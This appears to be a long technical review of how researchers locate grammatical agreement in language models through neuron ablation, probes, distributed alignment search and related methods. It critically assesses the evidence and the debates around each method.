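This ranking may favor units that play no part in choosing verbs. The last token of "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" comes well after the verb, so a unit may score highly because it responds to the mistake. The authors acknowledge that grammar involves more than detecting violations. The ranking also misses some units because it ignores the sign of activations. A unit with an activation of +2 on every grammatical sentence and −2 on every ungrammatical one would distinguish them perfectly but score zero.

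More generally, the two sets of sentences could differ in something besides grammaticality. If all the grammatical sentences had plural verbs, the ranking would pick out units that detect plural verbs. Researchers can prevent this by including equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, as Lakretz and colleagues did.

Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models*, build a comparison with other phenomena into the ranking itself. For every minimal pair, they subtract the model's activations on the ungrammatical sentence from those on the grammatical one. They then compare these difference vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Their Syntactic Sensitivity Index for a phenomenon is

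SSI = (average similarity between pairs of the same phenomenon) − (average similarity to pairs of other phenomena)

A high value means that a layer responds consistently to one kind of violation and differently to other kinds. Duan and colleagues use a similar score to rank individual units. A unit that responds to any odd sentence should get a low score, though it could do well on the t-test.

### Finding the same units again

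To check whether their ranking of units held across different sentences, Kryvosheieva and colleagues split each phenomenon's sentence pairs into two halves and ranked the units on each half separately. The two top-1% sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1% expected by chance. Some units might rank highly in both halves just because their activations are unusually large, so the researchers repeated the comparison using grammatical sentences randomly labeled "grammatical" or "ungrammatical". The overlap fell to 1.03%, which rules out that explanation.

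With five smaller batches, between 21% and 84% of the units appeared in all five sets, so the selection is clearly not noise. But BLiMP's sentences come from templates, and any accidental cue in a template would appear in every batch. The overlap between units selected on BLiMP and units selected on other collections of sentences is therefore more informative. This overlap was significant, although the evidence was modest (p = 0.03).

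Consistency also predicted importance poorly. Across the 67 phenomena, the overlap between halves had a weak and statistically insignificant correlation (0.16) with the damage from ablation.

Duan and colleagues tracked the index during training, using copies of GPT-2 Small that began from different random starts and were saved at intervals up to about 2 billion tokens. The index stayed near zero for the first 2 million tokens and then rose gradually, along with accuracy on minimal pairs. Sensitivity to ellipsis ("She can play the violin, and he can too") appeared first, mostly in lower layers, while sensitivity to agreement between determiners and nouns ("this book") developed more slowly and peaked in upper layers. After about 16 million tokens, the copies had converged on similar layer-level patterns, which Duan and colleagues compare to a critical period in human language learning. Ordinary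 probes showed no significant improvement between the untrained and the fully trained network, so on this evidence the index better measures what training adds.

In the trained copies, the index had almost the same profile across layers (average correlation 0.98), but the top-ranked units of two copies overlapped by only 1.49%. Duan and colleagues infer that the copies reach similar competence through different internal circuits.

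Near-chance overlap between the units identified in two separately trained copies of a model does not show that the copies use different mechanisms, because coordinates do not correspond between such copies, as McCann found. Researchers need to compare what the units do. Lakretz and colleagues report that their key findings held for networks trained from other random initializations.

### The damage from ablation

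For the causal test, Kryvosheieva and colleagues used half of the pairs to select units, set those units to zero, and measured accuracy on the other half. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 points when they ablated a random 1% of units.

The average hides large differences between models. Gemma lost 20.91 points and Mistral 12.72, while DeepSeek lost only 0.76, with inconsistent effects across phenomena. The five models other than Gemma and Mistral lost an average of 3.9 points. So the claim that these units are causally important has good support in Gemma and Mistral, some support in four other models, and almost none in DeepSeek.

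The authors repeated the experiment with other settings and found that the selected units always did more damage than random ones. The size of the gap varied considerably, though:

| Share of units and replacement value | Loss, selected units (points) | Loss, random units (points) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1%, zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5%, zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
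| 1%, mean | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

#### The cut-off

Zeroing a random 5% of units did nearly as much damage as zeroing the selected 5%. This is less surprising because the residual stream carries each coordinate from layer to layer, so zeroing a coordinate after layer 10 erases everything the first ten layers wrote there. In a model with 34 layers, a random 1% of units includes about 29% of the coordinates at one layer or another, and a random 5% includes about 83%. Zeroing 5% therefore damages most of the model, and the fall in accuracy reveals little about any particular unit.

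A low cut-off, by contrast, can leave out units that matter. Finding that the top 1% of units support agreement therefore does not show that the other 99% play no part, or that the boundary lies at 1%. Researchers would do better to report the damage at a range of cut-offs, for both selected and random units.

#### Zero, the mean or another input's value

The replacement value also affects what a researcher can conclude. Suppose a unit's activation is about 10 on all text, but 10.2 after plural subjects and 9.8 after singular ones.

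- Zero ablation changes the activation by about 10. This could disrupt the later layers badly, even if they never use the difference of 0.4. The result shows only that the model needs the unit to be somewhere near its normal value.
- Mean ablation sets it to 10. If accuracy falls, the model was using the way the unit varies, though perhaps for something other than number.
- Resample ablation patches in the activation from another input. If that input differs only in the number of the subject, the activation changes from 10.2 to 9.8. An effect on the verb then shows that information about number passes through this unit.

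Only resampling, which Finlayson and colleagues used, tests grammatical number directly. Zero ablation can approximate resampling in special cases. For example, unit 776 in the LSTM stores a value only when the subject is plural, so zero is probably near its usual value for singular subjects.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues say that for mean ablation they computed a single average over all units and layers in a model and gave every ablated unit that value, whereas the usual method gives each unit its own mean. In five of the seven models the single average was almost exactly zero, so mean ablation was practically the same as zero ablation. The much larger damage from ablating random units must therefore come mainly from the other two models, GPT-2 XL and Gemma. The experiment does not show what would happen under the usual method.

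### Comparisons with other abilities

Doing more damage than random units does not establish specificity, because the selected units may simply matter more for everything.

The ablations by Duan and colleagues illustrate the problem. They zeroed 467 of GPT-2's 9,216 units, about 5%, and measured perplexity on grammatical sentences. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty about each next token as an equivalent number of equally likely options. It rose by 631 on average, whereas ablating random units had a negligible effect. They conclude that the selected units are necessary for accurate syntactic predictions.

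But a model with a perplexity above 600 can hardly predict anything. Perplexity on grammatical sentences also cannot show whether the model still prefers them to ungrammatical ones, since ablation may have made both equally improbable. The result shows that the units matter to the model, but not whether they matter to grammar in particular.

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, used a much better control. They altered only part of the range of each MLP neuron they worked with. A neuron's pre-activation is its value before the nonlinear function. ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero, but many current models use smoother functions such as SiLU, which turns −1 into about −0.27 and −5 into about −0.03. Later layers can therefore distinguish two inputs even when both give the neuron a negative pre-activation.

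The team ran the models on Wikipedia text and selected the 1% of neurons in each layer whose pre-activations deviated most from a bell curve. They did not use a grammar test to make this selection. They call the selected neurons Wasserstein neurons, after the distance measure they used. They then set only these neurons' negative pre-activations to zero.

For comparison, they did the same to neurons at the bottom of the ranking, adding more until perplexity on ordinary text had risen by the same amount. This took 20% to 50% of all neurons, depending on the model. Both versions of a model were then about equally bad at predicting ordinary text, so general damage could not explain a difference in grammatical performance.

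They tested grammar on BLiMP and on TSE, a set of about 350,000 sentence pairs that covers subject-verb agreement, reflexive pronouns and words like "ever" that need a negative context. They also ran eight benchmarks of reasoning, reading and general knowledge. The table gives losses in percentage points. A minus sign marks an improvement, and the last column averages the eight benchmarks.

| Model | Neurons altered | TSE | BLiMP | Other benchmarks |
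|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wasserstein | 29.2 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| | Matched control | −1.5 | −0.3 | 10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Wasserstein | 30.0 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| | Matched control | −2.6 | 0.5 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | Wasserstein | 6.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| | Matched control | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

In Llama and Mistral, altering the Wasserstein neurons harmed grammar more than altering the control neurons did, but harmed performance on the other benchmarks less. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and it is good evidence of specificity because general damage cannot explain both results. Qwen showed only the first result, as altering its Wasserstein neurons also did slightly more harm on the other benchmarks than altering the controls.

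Most of the effect also comes from TSE, where Llama and Mistral fell to about 55%, not far above chance. Llama's drop on BLiMP was no larger than its average drop on the other benchmarks.

These neurons seem more likely to help the model keep track of sentence structure than to handle agreement specifically. Agreement would then suffer when this tracking fails. In Llama, the extra prediction errors were concentrated on determiners, punctuation, auxiliaries and particles, with no such excess for nouns or main verbs. One neuron in Pythia 1.4B mainly separated words like "for" from words like "the".

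Kong and colleagues found that the early layers were the most sensitive to damage, while Kryvosheieva and colleagues found their subject-verb agreement units mostly in the final layers. The two methods may well detect different stages of processing.

Their results also cast doubt on the idea that a neuron is the smallest unit worth naming. Zeroing the positive pre-activations of the same neurons raised perplexity more than zeroing the negative ones, so both positive and negative values matter, and labels based on a neuron's strongest activations miss one of the two. Reversing the sign of the negative outputs in 2% of neurons raised Llama's perplexity from 6.5 to 2,277, so the later layers depend on the sign of these outputs as well as their size.

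Another way to test specificity is to compare two kinds of grammar. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts rules that depend on hierarchical sentence structure with rules that depend only on word order. It reports behavioural and causal evidence that largely separate components process the two kinds. The comparison is demanding because components that helped with rule-following in general would appear in both groups.

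### Units shared between types of agreement

Kryvosheieva and colleagues' main claim is about agreement as a category. BLiMP covers English agreement between subjects and verbs, between determiners and nouns ("these books"), and between pronouns such as "herself" and the nouns they refer to. If a model processes these three types in related ways, the top-1% sets for each type should share units.

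| Type of agreement | Overlap within the type | With other types of agreement | With other grammatical phenomena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun | 68.91% | 22.05% | 8.23% |
| Subject-verb | 40.29% | 23.17% | 6.78% |
| Pronoun | 23.10% | 15.26% | 5.72% |

The authors conclude that agreement is a meaningful functional category inside these models. They also argue that the models have no general-purpose syntax units, because no unit appeared in the sets for all 67 phenomena. But one unit in Gemma appeared in 52 of them, which suggests that some units respond to almost any contrast between good and bad sentences.

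To check that the agreement units respond to grammar, the team built a control from BLiMP's grammatical sentences. They replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentences grammatical. Of the units that responded to these substitutions, 13.33% were also agreement units. The team notes that this overlap is lower than the overlap between units for different types of agreement, and takes this to mean that the agreement units mainly capture syntax.

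The comparison is less favourable than they suggest. Agreement units have a 13.33% overlap with units that respond to a changed word, which is only just below their 15.26% overlap with pronoun units and well above their 6% to 8% overlap with units for other grammatical phenomena. One possible reason is that an agreement pair also differs in a single word, while many other BLiMP pairs differ in word order or sentence structure. Some of the shared units may be responding to a word that does not fit its context, whatever the reason it does not fit.

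Overlap is also only a correlation. The decisive experiment would be to ablate the units for subject-verb agreement and test whether the model starts to treat "these book" as acceptable while unrelated phenomena stay intact. The authors acknowledge that further interventions are needed to show that the shared units are important.

#### Russian, Chinese and 57 languages

The team repeated the overlap analysis in Russian and Chinese, using only Gemma. The rankings were again consistent, with an average overlap between halves of 66% in Russian and 82% in Chinese. In Russian, different types of agreement shared 22% to 26% of their units, while agreement and other phenomena shared 16% to 19%. This gap was much smaller than in English.

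The authors' figures give little support for their claim that the pattern also holds in Chinese. Chinese verbs do not agree with their subjects, so the analysis used the number and gender of pronouns and the match between nouns and classifiers, the counting words that go between a numeral and a noun. Sentences that tested pronoun number shared 32% of their units, but different types of agreement shared only 0.5% to 2.5%, where chance is 1%. Classifiers had more in common with non-agreement phenomena than with the other types of agreement. Chinese pronoun number may therefore form a category in Gemma, but Chinese agreement as a whole does not seem to.

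Some units were shared between languages. English and Russian agreement shared about 10% of their units, and English and Chinese about 2%. The researchers then selected Gemma's units for subject-verb number agreement in 90 languages to test whether grammatical similarity explains the difference. The overlap ranged from 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton. For the 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, the overlap had a correlation of 0.46 with a standard measure of syntactic similarity over 1,586 pairs, so languages with more similar grammar tend to share more units.

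The reason is less certain because Serbo-Croatian and Czech, like many other pairs with similar grammar, are closely related and have many similar words and endings. The analysis does not separate these influences. The reported p-value, about 10⁻⁸³, is also far too small to take at face value, because each language appears in dozens of pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

### Single units or a direction

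Kryvosheieva and colleagues name two limitations that affect all of these results. Their method selects a fixed percentage of units, so it can miss grammatical information that is spread more widely. It also uses the model's native axes, although other axes might reveal a different structure. The second limitation is serious in the residual stream because the axes there are largely arbitrary.

Even a direction with random weights has some coordinates that contribute more than average to the readout, and these would be the same in both halves of the data. So a purely distributed representation could produce both main findings, that the rankings are stable and that disabling the selected units does more damage than disabling random ones.

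A researcher could test a claim about individual neurons by repeating the selection and ablation after a random rotation of the residual stream. If the ablation does just as much damage, the claim should be about a direction or a subspace instead.

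## Claims about distributed subspaces

A claim about a subspace does not depend on the model's axes. The researcher claims that the subject's number is represented along one direction, or within a small set of directions, and that the model uses it to select the verb form, rather than that certain neurons make verbs agree with their subjects. Rotating the residual stream rotates the direction too, so it does not change whether the claim is true. The claim can also be true when each coordinate carries only a tiny part of the signal, a case that ablating neurons one at a time misses.

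The residual stream of GPT-2 Small has 768 coordinates at each position but infinitely many directions, which makes the right one hard to find. Researchers usually search for it by training, and most disputes about subspaces concern what the training itself contributes.

### Reading, erasing and replacing

Let v be a vector of length 1, and let h be the model's activation at the last word of "The keys to the cabinet". The dot product v · h gives the reading of h along v. Suppose that this reading is about 5 after plural subjects and about 3 after singular ones. A researcher can then do three things:

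- *Read* the number. A probe that answers "plural" whenever the reading is above 4 will nearly always be right. This shows presence.
- *Erase* the number by giving every activation the same reading, such as the mean, 4. If the model was using v, it should now be unsure whether to write "are" or "is".
- *Replace* the number by changing the reading from 5 to 3. If the model was using v, it should now prefer "is".

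Replacing is the most precise test because it predicts a specific error, in which the model repeatedly gives the verb the wrong number. General damage can make the model's verb predictions less certain, but it will rarely cause that error repeatedly.

Erasing a property is harder to interpret. Many researchers do this by subtracting the whole component along v, which makes the reading 0 and has the same drawback as setting a neuron to zero. The results can also be unstable. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes 2021 experiments in which Tucker and colleagues erased information that a probe had identified. This changed the models' behaviour in predictable ways, but not consistently across models or probes.

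One reason may be that plural and singular sentences differ along many directions, and a probe can find one that the later layers do not use.

### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether models whose syntax is easier to recover with a probe are also better at grammar. They trained three kinds of probe on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The probes were trained to recover each sentence's dependency tree, which links every word to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", one link joins "keys" to the verb. A probe's score is the share of links it recovers. They then checked whether this score predicted a model's accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs.

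Across all of BLiMP, none of the three probes had a statistically significant relationship with accuracy. For subject-verb agreement, all three relationships were slightly negative and explained at most about 4% of the differences between models. The only significant results were for two of the probes, on agreement between pronouns and their antecedents. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even these, because an unrelated control probe, which they had trained on word meanings, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms.

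They also checked, for individual sentences in two difficult agreement tests, whether the probe recovered the crucial link between subject and verb and whether the model chose the right verb. They did the same with two tests of another construction. In three of the four tests, the two outcomes matched in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models.

This is good evidence that a probe score cannot replace a test of behaviour. It is weaker evidence that models do not use the structure that the probes recover, because Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on any activations. All the models could also represent trees well enough for agreement, in which case a slightly more readable tree would not help further.

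### Two studies of grammaticality

Two 2026 papers looked for a direction that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones of every kind, a more general target than number. Both relied on probes, but with much better controls than usual.

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe without any examples from linguists. They took 50,000 sentences from news articles and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. The probe learned to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the activation at the last token. The researchers then applied it to BLiMP, whose errors are far subtler.

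On subject-verb agreement, the probe gave the grammatical sentence the higher score in 88% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model. Average log-probability per token was higher for the grammatical sentence in 79% to 88% of pairs. On pronoun agreement, probability did better in all six models. The probe did clearly worse than probability on pairs that differ only in plausibility, which suggests that it had not simply learned to detect unlikely sentences. Without further training, it matched or beat probability on most tests in six other languages.

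The signal seems to be spread widely. When Wang and colleagues restricted the probe to about ten coordinates chosen from all layers, it still worked well, and probes on random sets of the same size also beat chance.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe that leaves little room for learning the task. They averaged the activations of grammatical sentences, averaged those of ungrammatical ones and took the difference:

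θ = (mean of grammatical activations) − (mean of ungrammatical activations)

The probe labels a sentence grammatical if the dot product of the sentence's centred activations with θ is positive. Li and Kim computed θ from example sentences in linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP's 67 phenomena in 25 models. They counted the probe as successful on a phenomenon if its accuracy was significantly higher than with shuffled labels, and by at least five percentage points. The success rate ranged from 13% of phenomena in the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, to 94% in Qwen3 14B. Even in the five strongest models, accuracy in English averaged only about 67%.

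They then tried to explain the result away:

- *Probability.* They computed θ from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that tracked probability should then have failed, but no model's average accuracy fell by more than 3.2 points.
- *Plausibility.* Accuracy was only about one point lower, on average, on sentences that made no sense.
- *General oddness.* They computed similar directions for properties such as truth and plausibility, and subtracted from θ the part that pointed the same way. The probe worked about as well as before. Subtracting the average direction from other grammatical phenomena instead reduced it to chance, so the procedure can remove a signal when there is one.

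This is quite convincing evidence that a grammaticality direction exists, at least in larger models, but neither study shows that a model uses it. The subtraction in Li and Kim's last test changed only the probe, not the model, and they leave causal links to future work.

There is also reason to doubt that this direction helps the model choose verbs. Li and Kim used the token just before the error as a control and found no signal, as expected, because neither sentence contains an error yet. But the model predicts the verb from that position. The direction separates the sentences only after the model has read "are" or "is", so it cannot have determined the choice of verb. It might affect the words that follow, and a researcher could test this by shifting activations along θ after a wrong verb.

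### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for the subspace and tests it by replacement at the same time. For agreement, it works like this:

1. Write the hypothesis as a small algorithm with a named variable. Here the variable N is the number of the subject, and the algorithm outputs "are" if N is plural and "is" if N is singular.
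2. Choose a place in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 8 at the last word before the verb, and a number of dimensions k.
3. Collect pairs of prompts, a base and a source. Work out what the algorithm would output for the base if N had its value from the source. With the base "The key to the cabinets" and the source "The keys to the cabinet", the answer is "are".
4. Start with a random rotation of the activation space. Rotate both activations, replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back.
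5. Run the rest of the model and measure how far its output is from the algorithm's. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the error. The model's own weights stay fixed.
6. Test the final rotation on new pairs.

Steps 4 and 5 search for a projection P onto a k-dimensional subspace. The replacement is

h′ = h + P(h_source − h)

For k = 1 and a direction v, the second term is (v · h_source − v · h)v. Take v = (0.6, 0.8), a base activation (1, 2) and a source activation (4, 3). The reading along v is 2.2 for the base and 4.8 for the source, so the researcher adds 2.6 times v to the base and gets (2.56, 4.08). The new reading along v matches the source's 4.8, and the reading at right angles to v is unchanged. Neither coordinate equals its value in the source, so patching individual neurons could not have made this change.

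The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of base-source pairs for which the patched model gives the algorithm's answer. A patch that does nothing will score about 50% if half the pairs have the same grammatical number in base and source, but about 0% if none do. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for pairs that match in number and pairs that differ.

The choice of pairs also matters because DAS could not distinguish the subject's number from the attractor's if the two matched in every training pair. In the pair from step 3, they change in opposite directions, so a subspace that carries the attractor's number will produce the wrong verb.

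The choice of k matters too. With k = 768 in GPT-2 Small, the patch replaces the entire activation, so the result isn't evidence about any particular subspace. But even a single direction has 767 adjustable values, so it can easily overfit to a few hundred pairs, including to the particular words in them.

In 2024, Aryaman Arora, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Potts brought such methods to linguistic tasks with a benchmark called CausalGym. They adapted minimal pairs from an earlier collection, SyntaxGym, and measured how strongly replacing activations along a direction changed a model's predictions. In Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, DAS found directions with larger effects than those found by linear probes and the other methods tested. They then used DAS to study two harder constructions in copies of Pythia 1B saved during training, one of which involves words like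 "ever" that need a negative context. The mechanisms for both appeared in distinct stages rather than gradually.

DAS had an advantage in this comparison because it is trained to maximise the kind of effect that the benchmark measured. The ranking shows that DAS finds the directions with the most control over the output, which may not be the ones the model ordinarily uses. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites CausalGym as one example of such methods sometimes scoring above chance on models with random weights, which have learned no grammar.

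### A patch that creates its own path

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how a replacement can work perfectly along a direction that the model does not use. For example, a component might have two coordinates. Coordinate 1 is +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but it has no effect on later layers. A positive value in coordinate 2 would make the model more likely to predict "are", but the value is 0 for every real sentence. The information about number that the model actually uses passes through a different component.

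The base is singular, (−1, 0), and the source is plural, (1, 0).

| Direction of the patch | Patched activation | Effect on the verb |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | None, because later layers ignore coordinate 1 |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | None, because coordinate 2 is 0 in both sentences |
| (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | A push towards "are" |

The third row follows from the formula for k = 1. The readings of the base and the source along (1, 1)/√2 are −0.71 and 0.71. Multiplying their difference, 1.41, by the direction gives (1, 1), and adding this to the base (−1, 0) gives (0, 1).

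The patch reads the difference in number from coordinate 1 and writes half of it into coordinate 2. DAS would score this direction highly, because the output follows the source. A researcher would report that the model gets the subject's number from this component, although it does not in an ordinary run. Makelov and colleagues call coordinate 1 causally disconnected and coordinate 2 dormant.

They expect the problem to be common inside MLPs. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity don't affect the layer's output. Many of these dimensions can still vary with the subject's grammatical number.

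To show that this happens in practice, they used the indirect object identification task. GPT-2 should continue a sentence such as "Anna and Tom were in the kitchen, and Tom handed a cup to" with the name that occurs only once, "Anna". An earlier analysis had found that the model detects the repeated name, in part by its position, and that the MLP in layer 8 plays no significant part. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS with k = 1 in this MLP and in the residual stream just after it, using pairs of sentences in which the two names swap places. They then removed the part of each direction that the next weight matrix maps to zero, and patched along what was left.

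| What the patch replaces | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Share of predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

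A reduction of 100% means that the average preference for the right name is gone. The MLP results look suspicious even without the check in the third row, because replacing one direction in the activation removed nearly half of this preference, while replacing the entire activation slightly strengthened it. Either the rest of the activation normally cancels that direction's effect, or the direction acts through a path that is normally inactive.

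The residual-stream direction is much more credible, because replacing the whole vector there also has a large effect. Makelov and colleagues found a second direction without DAS, by calculating which change in the residual stream would most shift the attention of the later heads that copy a name. Patching along it removed 111.5% of the preference. Because two such different methods both found an effective direction there, the result is less likely to be an accident of training. The DAS direction still had a larger effect than the whole vector, which is a little odd and might mean that its training exaggerated a real effect.

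### The reply

Several of DAS's developers responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as discoveries about how networks represent information. They also make three more specific objections.

Wu and colleagues' main objection is that the check for ignored parts can reject a good direction. They use a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' own paper. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The third value is the obvious carrier of the signal. If x is 1 and the source is 5, patching the third value makes the output 5. But when Wu and colleagues removed the ignored part of this direction, leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2), patching along what remained made the output only 1.8.

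This calculation is flawed because the patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it would make the result worse, but the output becomes 5, so the good direction passes the check. The misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also passes. A network with a single output responds to only one direction of its hidden values, and removing the ignored part of any direction that has an effect leaves that same direction. So the check cannot separate good directions from misleading ones in this network. It is more informative in a real MLP with 768 outputs, but it should not be the only evidence.

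Wu and colleagues' second objection is that the effect is small. When they reproduced the experiment, patching the MLP direction flipped 4% of predictions, while patching the residual-stream direction flipped 70%. They would treat 4% as a failure to find anything, and argue that no careful user of DAS would have been misled. They add that a percentage reduction in preference can sound impressive when little has changed. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the preference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components that each removed half of the preference would reliably change the answer.

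The third objection is to a separate experiment on factual knowledge, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction can only learn to return the source's answer. DAS, like any other method that learns from data, needs many training examples and separate test examples.

The second and third objections are sound, and they make the problem less alarming in practice, but they do not remove it. In the two-coordinate example, the patch changes the verb in old and new sentences alike, so a high score on new data would not reveal the problem. The path does not matter if the researcher claims only that changes along a direction can control the verb. But the claim that the model uses the direction to make verbs agree is false if the patch works through a path that is inactive in ordinary runs.

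The reply also gives a good example of how directions can reveal information that a layer carries but an analysis of single heads would miss. In layer 8, Wu and colleagues tried to find the position of the repeated name in each attention head separately, and scored 0% for every one. Two heads that earlier work had singled out scored less than 20% together. The combined output of all the heads scored about 48%.

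### The danger of flexible maps

DAS uses a rotation, so it can only find subspaces in which the variable lies along straight directions. A model might store grammatical number in a more complicated way, so a researcher could let the method learn a non-linear map instead. The only formal requirement is that the map be reversible, so that the researcher can go from activations to the algorithm's variables and back.

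Sutter and colleagues proved that this freedom can make the result meaningless. With no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the steps of the algorithm in order.
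- The network solves the task.

The first four are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues also prove that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding.

Roughly, the theorem holds because each input produces a different activation. When the researcher mixes variables from a base and a source, the mixture usually matches no real input. An unrestricted map can send each mixture to whichever activation makes the network output the algorithm's answer. The map then contains the rule, and the network only has to convert that activation into a word.

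The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data, so experiments are needed to test this. Sutter and colleagues used the same name task and a hypothesis about the order of the names. Only the two larger Pythia models they tested, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. Yet a non-linear map reached perfect accuracy in models of every size with random weights, even though these networks did not meet the fifth assumption.

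The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The score of linear maps rose roughly along with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training. The most flexible non-linear map scored nearly perfectly throughout, so its score could not be used to tell what the model had learned. This map also failed when tested on names absent from its training data.

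This is a strong practical reason to restrict the maps, although it does not prove that models store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify their intuition in favour of linear maps. Linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so they too may learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think a feature is linear, but otherwise see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

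There is some evidence that language models represent causal variables linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that represents one non-linearly. The known exceptions are smaller or specialised networks, such as recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols. Some features of language models do need several dimensions, but a linear subspace with k above 1 can hold them. Sutter and colleagues cite work that they consider strong evidence that some concepts are encoded non-linearly. This is compatible with the 2025 paper's claim, because a model can encode a concept without using it as a causal variable. For grammatical number, a linear map is a sensible default, and it makes sense to fit any more flexible map to an untrained copy of the model first.

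### Activations outside the normal range

The misleading patch and the flexible map both get their results from activations that no real sentence produces. In the two-coordinate example, real activations are always (−1, 0) or (1, 0), but the patch creates (0, 1).

If the researcher compares the patched reading along (1, 1)/√2 with normal readings, it will look ordinary, because the patch copied it from a real sentence. The abnormal value lies along coordinate 2, so the researcher has to check other directions, especially those that the later layers respond to.

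Makelov and colleagues measured the output of the layer 8 MLP along the direction that most affects the later attention heads. In ordinary runs, this output differed only slightly between the two orders of names. After the patch, it differed strongly and in the opposite direction, as one would expect if a dormant path had become active.

However, most useful interventions create activations that combine information in ways no real sentence does. For example, if a researcher changes the activation for "The key to the cabinet" to represent a plural subject, the rest of the activation may still carry the information that the subject is the word "key". Such a combination is a problem only if the unusual part lies along a direction that later layers use to compute the output. It may then be the whole cause of the intervention's effect.

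Wu and colleagues reason that understanding a network's computation requires studying how its activations vary across real inputs, and they note that ordinary patching stays within that variation. This holds when the researcher replaces a component's whole activation, since the new value comes from a real run. A subspace patch, as used in DAS, instead combines parts of two activations. This makes DAS more precise than ordinary patching, but it may give the component a value that no real input would produce.

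### Checks for a subspace claim

A well-supported claim specifies the layer, the position, the number of dimensions and the kind of sentence. For example, "a one-dimensional subspace after layer 8 carries the subject's number to the verb in sentences with one attractor" is specific enough to test, unlike "the model has an agreement direction."

| Check | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|
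| Replace the whole activation at the same place | The verb hardly changes, although the subspace patch changes it |
| Score separately the pairs in which the verb should change and those in which it should not | The overall score is high only because of pairs in which nothing should change |
| Use pairs in which subject and attractor differ in number | The verb follows the attractor |
| Repeat the search on an untrained copy of the model | The score is nearly as high |
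| Remove the part of the direction that the next weights ignore, and rescale the rest to length 1 | Most of the effect disappears |
| Compare patched and ordinary activations along directions that affect later layers | The patched values never occur in ordinary runs |
| Find the direction a second way, for example from the difference between plural and singular averages | The second direction has no effect on the verb |
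| Measure tense, pronouns and other abilities under the same patch | They change about as much as agreement does |
| Test on pairs that played no part in the training, with new nouns and verbs | The score falls sharply |

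## Claims about learned features

DAS searches for a subspace that carries a variable the researcher has already named, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no prior hypothesis. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and decide afterwards what each one stands for. The term can mislead, because a learned feature may not match anything the model uses.

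Researchers hope that a good dictionary will undo superposition by giving each overlapping feature its own entry. If it does, "This feature makes the verb plural" is a claim about one of the model's real units. Much of the debate about SAEs is over whether their dictionaries recover these units.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a list of feature values f, and a decoder, which turns f back into an approximation of h, written ĥ. Hanna and Mueller (2025), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, use the basic design:

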